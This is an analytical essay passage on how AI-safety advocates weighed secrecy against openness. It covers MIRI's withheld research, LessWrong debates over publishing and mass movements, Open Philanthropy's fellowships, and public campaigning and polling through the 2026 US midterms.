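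In 2018, MIRI left outreach to others, partly because it thought most work motivated by AI risk was already outreach of some kind. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes broad public communication and policy change as its new top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development. MIRI (2025) told donors that several members of Congress had found a book by Yudkowsky and Soares valuable, but that it was not yet clear how much action would follow.

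### The argument over publishing

Other alignment researchers had also become cautious about sharing their work. Despite its mocking title, the LessWrong post *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues seriously against this caution. It criticizes "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI stay out of the field or keep their research to themselves to avoid hastening powerful AI. The post argues that this can slow progress only slightly, because everyone else carries on, while alignment researchers stop talking freely and lose touch with the people building the most advanced systems.

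Raemon also thinks that safe topics may be the wrong ones to study. Working out how to build an aligned general intelligence requires learning something about how to build a general intelligence, so researchers who avoid every idea that might advance capabilities may avoid the ideas most likely to help.

The post quotes someone involved in MIRI's research who thought MIRI had been "overly cautious". MIRI had feared that if it discussed its work even with other alignment researchers, a useful way of thinking would spread through them to OpenAI. This person thought there was too little evidence for that fear and that MIRI should have shared more.

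One commenter disliked the post's tone but replied to it in detail. They couldn't judge whether MIRI had been too cautious, because they didn't know what it was keeping secret. Other outsiders have the same problem, since they would need to see the research to decide whether MIRI was right to hide it.

The commenter did defend withholding ideas that matter only if they are true and that, if true, anyone who builds advanced AI will have to discover along the way. A researcher can withhold such an idea, keep thinking about it, and discuss it freely once somebody else has published it. The argument works best for ideas that other safety researchers don't need in the meantime.

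In reply, the post's author suggested that researchers should stop thinking about timelines (how soon powerful AI arrives) and ask only how to reduce the risk. The commenter answered that an earlier arrival is part of the risk, so ignoring it makes no sense, even if one publication usually has a tiny effect. They preferred to decide case by case, but admitted that this was stressful and that they would never know whether they had decided correctly. Deciding case by case seems better than a blanket rule in either direction, though it requires the forecasts that Soares found difficult.

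### Hidden projects, withheld contents and imposed silence

People who talk privately to an AI company may conceal that the talks are happening, so hearing nothing about them is weak evidence that nobody is talking, as it was with unadvertised meetups. MIRI, by contrast, announced its project and explained why it was secret, but withheld the contents. A newcomer in 2019 could tell that somebody was doing such research but had no good way to judge its quality.

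Sometimes people want to share what they know, but someone else stops them. Until journalists exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

The dark forest model fits this case badly because the company wanted silence but some of its former employees didn't. An outsider who noticed how few of them complained might have concluded that they had little to complain about. Earning people's trust might get you into a private meetup, but it would not have released these former employees from a contract.

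### Concealing beliefs

Several people in AI safety have argued for more openness, mostly about beliefs rather than research results. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) criticized people who privately wanted to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Many of these people thought a halt was infeasible and said little about it in public so that politicians and companies would take their milder proposals seriously. Leahy and Alfour call this lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false.

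Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies commit to safety measures as their systems become more powerful. Leahy and Alfour thought many people believed development should stop but said so much less loudly than they endorsed these policies. As a result, others often told Leahy and Alfour that they were in a minority, and companies used the apparent disagreement against them.

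Concealed beliefs can easily make a majority view look like a minority one. Imagine 100 experts, of whom 60 want to stop and 40 don't. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second state their views publicly, the public hears 6 experts in favour of stopping and 20 against. Only 23% of the experts the public hears favour stopping, which gives the next person who favours it more reason to keep quiet.

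The most popular reply objected to the word "lying", arguing that someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if they think it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference. Another commenter complained that this criticism of the essay's wording had drawn attention away from its substance. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, the participant OliviaJ agreed that unstated beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but thought the accusations of lying and cowardice were mistaken. OliviaJ had once held a view much like Leahy and Alfour's, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

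Newcomers have a particular reason to share Leahy and Alfour's frustration. One LessWrong commenter recalled in 2023 that people in AI governance had often told them to trust the pragmatists, who supposedly favoured strong regulation but weren't allowed to say so yet. The commenter had come to think this was probably wrong, or at least oversold. Newcomers can't check such assurances, and the people giving them can always say the right time hasn't come.

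In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that bluntness also works better. He described a dinner with an elected official where the other guests, urged to speak their minds, only suggested that AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that their own bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

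Soares's other evidence came from advance readers of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He thought they had approached only seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. However, most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately had yet endorsed it publicly. Endorsing a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting for strict regulation. The responses show that some influential people will accept a blunt message, but they don't show that bluntness changes policy.

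The dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required annual safety reports from AI companies, shows how hard it is to interpret such evidence. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed it, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industrial regulation because it never made the danger clear. Soares recognised that each had taken the veto as support for what they already believed. When the endorsements arrived, the drafter conceded they were somewhat surprising, but still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have done better.

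Soares's case for speaking openly rests partly on conversations at private dinners. He wasn't free to share all the details, so readers can't examine some of his evidence.

This essay is consistent with the secrecy Soares announced in 2018. A person can withhold a technical result that might help someone build dangerous AI and still say plainly that AI is dangerous. His advice also doesn't conflict directly with Raemon's remark about companies that stop listening. Soares used "courage" to mean naming the real problem, and he said that people could do so politely. Someone could tell a company in private that its work may kill everyone without calling its staff terrible people. It is uncertain whether the company would keep inviting someone who said the same thing in public, and Leahy and Alfour believed that people stayed quiet to keep such access.

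### When reporters find quiet influence

Influence that its backers haven't publicised can look secretive to outsiders who discover it. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a little-known nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-authored a White House document on AI rights, told Politico, "It's all kind of hidden."

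Much of it was poorly hidden, and Politico found many of the fellows' positions on Horizon's own website. Horizon's director said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk. Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other groups fund similar fellowships. But Politico also described a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with Open Philanthropy funding, who had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff. He asked a group of recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final.

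That explanation may well be true, and circulating an unfinished draft is normal. But reporters and their readers have no particular reason to assume the explanation is true when the author's employer takes money from a funder with close ties to AI companies. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune a few days later, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" in Washington.

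Prominently disclosing who paid the fellows would have made the charge of secrecy much harder to sustain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, objected specifically to the use of an intermediary and called for full disclosure. Disclosure would not have satisfied Venkatasubramanian and others, who objected to the policies themselves because they thought these would distract Congress from existing harms and protect large companies from competition.

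Similar suspicions were still appearing three years later. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Within a week, Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described how the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, a philanthropic movement closely aligned with Open Philanthropy, for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the administration called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

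## The AI mass movement that was not built

One of the cases in *Dark Forest Theories* involves no hiding. Raemon imagines someone asking why the people who worry about AI aren't building a giant mass movement to raise public awareness. He answers that many versions might do more harm than good. A movement could make AI a partisan issue, which would make it harder to win the votes a law needs from both parties. The people involved had therefore focused on narrower lobbying.

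A newcomer who hears this reason still has to judge whether it is sound. It is a forecast about American politics, which they can now compare with three and a half years of events.

### Why a movement might cost votes

Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents block a bill by refusing to end debate. In 2023 Democrats and allied independents held 51 seats and Republicans controlled the House, so an AI law needed support from both parties.

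Suppose, for illustration, that quiet lobbying would win over 40 Democratic senators and 20 Republicans, while a mass movement would win over all 51 Democrats but only 7 Republicans. The lobbyists' bill would pass with 60 votes, but the movement's would fail with 58 despite having every Democrat's support.

This example assumes that lobbying works well, but senators may not take up an issue that no voters are pressing. If lobbying alone would win only 25 Democrats and 10 Republicans, the bill would fail with or without the movement, though the movement would bring it within two votes of passing. Raemon's argument therefore depends on lobbying nearly succeeding without public pressure. His post gives no reason to expect that, although it does give one to expect movements to be divisive.

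A LessWrong comment of 13 June 2023, almost certainly by Raemon, developed the argument as the "Dark Forest Theory of AI Mass Movements". It described newcomers who keep arriving, notice that there is no movement and ask whether everyone is blind. The comment allowed that LessWrong's users might be biased against mainstream politics, but said there were also real reasons for caution. It argued that movements are hard to aim and that reducing the danger from AI probably requires very specific measures, so a badly aimed movement might achieve nothing or make things worse.

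A movement would also make bargains harder to strike, because nobody can offer to keep a campaign quiet once thousands of strangers have joined it. The comment replied to an essay proposing that people worried about extinction keep their campaigning outside the mainstream, perhaps in exchange for private support in their dealings with AI companies and officials.

The comment then conceded that a movement to shut down AI might arise whether or not the specialists wanted one, and that without their help it might be a "much stupider worse version of itself".

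Suppose a movement would do 2 units of harm if specialists helped to steer it and 10 if it arose without them. Building one would then do 2 units of harm, while the expected harm of staying out would be 10 units multiplied by the chance that one arises anyway. Staying out is better only if that chance is below 20%. The conclusion also depends on whether specialists can steer a movement at all, which the comment's remark about aiming gives some reason to doubt.

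Others in that discussion thought the caution had already gone too far. One complained that people worried about AI had been "asleep on sentry duty", perhaps because they feared losing their mostly illusory influence over the companies. This commenter wanted them to tell the public that the companies were trying to make human labour worthless, and thought most people would object to that goal even if the technical problem of controlling AI were solved.

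### The college club

A reader gave up the idea of an "AI Risk Club" at a local college. AI risk still sounded too much like science fiction to most people, so the reader feared the club would generate "more heat than light" and attract the wrong kind of attention.

Raemon's argument about mass movements doesn't support that decision. A club at one college can't set the parties in Congress against each other, and it doesn't need to agree on a law. The reader may have had good local reasons for waiting, but they thought a warning about national politics confirmed their worry about something much smaller.

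Other student groups reported encouraging results from open recruitment. Mukobi, who planned a group at Stanford, proposed mass outreach to a wide range of students, followed by quick tests to find a core of promising ones. In a June 2023 update, Mukobi called the group's first academic year "quite successful", though the group had departed significantly from the plan. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* reported at least 15 active members, nearly all seriously considering careers in the field, and urged other colleges to start similar groups.

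*AI Safety University Groups* reports that about 30 of the 33 participants at Georgia Tech had no previous involvement with the university's effective altruism group. Organisers who spoke only to people they knew through that group would have missed most of them. However, these are the organisers' own accounts, and students whose clubs fail early rarely write about them.

A better objection to amateur outreach is the risk of "idea inoculation", in which someone who first hears a weak version of an argument becomes resistant to a stronger one later. One participant raised it in the discussion of *Expanding the number of people*, a LessWrong post in favour of recruiting more people to work on alignment. Another thought that many people doing fairly good outreach might be better than a few doing it very well.

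The harm from inoculation depends on who else would have reached the same students. Suppose a clumsy talk to 50 students recruits 2 and puts off 20. If one in 20 of those put off would later have heard a better case and joined, the talk gains 2 recruits and loses 1. If one in four would have joined, it gains 2 and loses 5. Amateur outreach therefore does more harm where somebody else is already doing it well than where nobody else is doing it. A newcomer can find out which situation they are in by checking for existing groups first, as Raemon advised.

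Raemon did not rule out the club, since he allowed that people might be neglecting good ways to reach the public. When he warned against charging ahead, a commenter agreed that newcomers alarmed about AI on LessWrong showed "a clear pattern" of doing so. Some people did need the warning, but a cautious student is more likely to heed it than someone who already thinks everyone else is blind.

It is hard to know how often this happened, because a person who decides not to start a club usually leaves no record. This reader's decision is known only because they mentioned it in a comment. They meant to wait only "for the time being", but people may go on using Raemon's model long after the conditions that made waiting sensible have changed.

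### Public campaigning from 2023 to 2026

Public campaigning had begun before Raemon's post. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May, AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent people made these appeals, and they asked little of ordinary readers beyond a signature.

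Some campaigners did want a movement, but in 2023 there was none large enough to affect an election. PauseAI started that year, and *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory of groups, describes it as an activist movement with local chapters that press leaders to coordinate and build a "pause button". Amateurs also used the extinction statement in their outreach. *Get Involved*, a page on a personal website, quotes it in full and invites readers to choose among seven kinds of outreach according to their situation.

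By 2024 MIRI had made public communication its priority, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had served in the Obama and Biden administrations. A loud campaign could evidently attract people from both parties, although signing a statement is much easier than agreeing on a bill.

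The issue also entered electoral politics that month. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that two state legislators known for their work on AI safety were running for the House of Representatives. They were Scott Wiener, who had written California's SB 1047, and Alex Bores of New York.

By the midterm elections of November 2026, public opposition to AI was widespread, but most of it had little to do with extinction. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counted 41 ballot measures about data centres and reported that all but one went against the centres.

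People disagree about how much AI affected the rest of the vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) judged that AI had not decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Just before the election, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than one voter in 200 named AI or data centres as the most important issue. AI alone therefore probably did not decide many votes, but it could still have influenced voters who ranked another issue first.

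The concession in the June 2023 comment therefore looks prescient. Something like a movement did arise, largely around the themes of jobs and economic power that the impatient commenter had recommended. It was also poorly aimed for someone worried about extinction. A town that bans a data centre doesn't require anyone to test a model, and the developer may build elsewhere. The effect on AI development could still be large. Hashim reported a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity.

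Some writers on AI policy now urge safety advocates to work with this broader opposition. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that ordinary worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance are connected to specialists' fears about humans losing control. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* opposes a narrow bargain over federal law that would override state AI laws. It warns that abandoning allies to get such a deal would confirm suspicions that safety advocates are close to industry and make it harder for them to build coalitions later. Raemon's worry in 2023 was the reverse, that a movement would get in the way of bargains.

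### Whether concern has polarized

Polls of the whole electorate can't show whether concern is partisan. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. If an electorate divides evenly between two parties, 55% opposition could mean 55% in each party, or 85% in one and 25% in the other. Only the second would confirm Raemon's fear. The same applies to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, which reported that 26% of voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative.

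The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in earlier Pew surveys, but after two years of open letters and protests, the two groups were about equally concerned. The survey came before the election campaign, however, and the question was about daily life, not extinction or any particular law.

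*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters in a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. This result is harder to interpret because trust in a party is different from concern about a technology, but it suggests that voters had not come to see AI as the Democrats' issue.

Politicians were more divided by party. Merchant cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Hendrix (2026) collected victory speeches on these themes in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*. In one, Sherrod Brown, newly elected to the Senate from Ohio, said, "I do not work for data centers." Meanwhile, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruists for spreading "doom". Voters often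 follow their party's leaders, so the balance Pew found in 2025 may not last.

The parties could divide over AI without a safety movement causing it. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted a widening party gap in the use of AI for campaigning, with Republicans ahead because they had adopted it first. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* described a federal order against state AI laws as a challenge to voters in both Democratic and Republican states, and expected candidates to exploit the issue. Parties look for issues that help them win, and they would have found AI even if safety advocates had kept quiet about extinction.

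The election also changed how much polarization matters. Hashim expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need only four Republicans to reach 60. In the earlier example, the movement won every Democrat and one Republican in seven. The same proportions in a Senate with 56 Democrats would give it about 62 votes, enough to overcome a filibuster. So a movement that divided the parties might be able to pass a bill in 2027, even though that division could have sunk one in 2023.

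The president could still veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, partly because the defeat may lead to changes among the president's advisers, but admits this is uncertain. If Hashim is wrong, support from both parties remains as important as Raemon thought.

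We can't tell from this what an earlier or larger movement would have done. It might have produced a strong law in 2024, or made AI safety a Democratic cause before most Republicans had formed an opinion. The figures from 2025 fit both Raemon's view and its opposite. Concern may have stayed balanced because campaigners were restrained, or because the issue doesn't divide people easily. Raemon said only that many versions of a movement might do harm. The figures do count against the stronger view that any visible campaign would quickly split the public, but he never held that view.

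### Attacks on visible campaigners

One commenter on *Dark Forest Theories* said the name suggested that everyone is hiding because everyone is hunting. Raemon argued against a mass movement because he feared that campaigners would damage their own cause, not that anyone would hunt them. Even so, some people who campaigned visibly on AI did attract powerful opponents.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this raised questions about who was funding the company's critics. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI had also demanded private messages about a California AI safety bill. He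 accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics.

OpenAI's explanation fits the questions about Musk better than it fits the demand for messages about legislation. Whatever the motive, a small nonprofit that receives such a subpoena has to spend time and money on lawyers. But the subpoenas also brought the critics a good deal of publicity, and a senior OpenAI employee publicly expressed unease about them. A company that subpoenas its critics has to do so under its own name, unlike Liu's hunters, who can destroy a target without anyone learning who fired.

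Bores, who had sponsored a New York bill requiring large AI developers to have safety plans, faced a more direct attack. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, chose him as a target. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* lists OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the network's donors. The network's leaders said that bills like his would create a patchwork of state rules, slow American progress and help China.

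This is much closer to "visibility invites attack" than anything in Raemon's post, since Bores became a target because of his prominent work on AI regulation. But he could not have done that work in hiding, because a legislator has to put his name on a bill. He also tried to use the attack to his advantage, citing his willingness to stand up to such donors as a reason to vote for him. His primary had nine candidates, so its outcome would be a poor measure of how well the spending worked.

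Hashim reported that Leading the Future lost its only competitive race on general election night, in South Carolina, while committees favouring AI safety did well. He expected members of Congress to fear the industry's money less after these results, which implies that the threat of such spending had kept some of them quiet.
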